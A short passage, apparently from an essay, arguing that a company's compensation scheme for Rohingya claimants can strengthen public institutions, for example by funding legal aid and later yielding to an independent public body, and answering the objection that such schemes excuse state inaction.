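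Besides leaving claimants free to sue, a scheme can also support public institutions. The company could add 5% to every award to fund independent legal aid, which would give local lawyers and judges more cases of this kind. It could also state in advance that a public body would be strong enough to replace the company's panel once that body can issue binding decisions, publishes its results and is independent of the government.

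None of this guarantees that a government will act, and some will use the scheme as an excuse not to. But the objection holds only where the state would build fair courts if people demanded them. The Rohingya fled a state that an international court has now found responsible for genocide, and their children could not wait for that state to give them fair courts.
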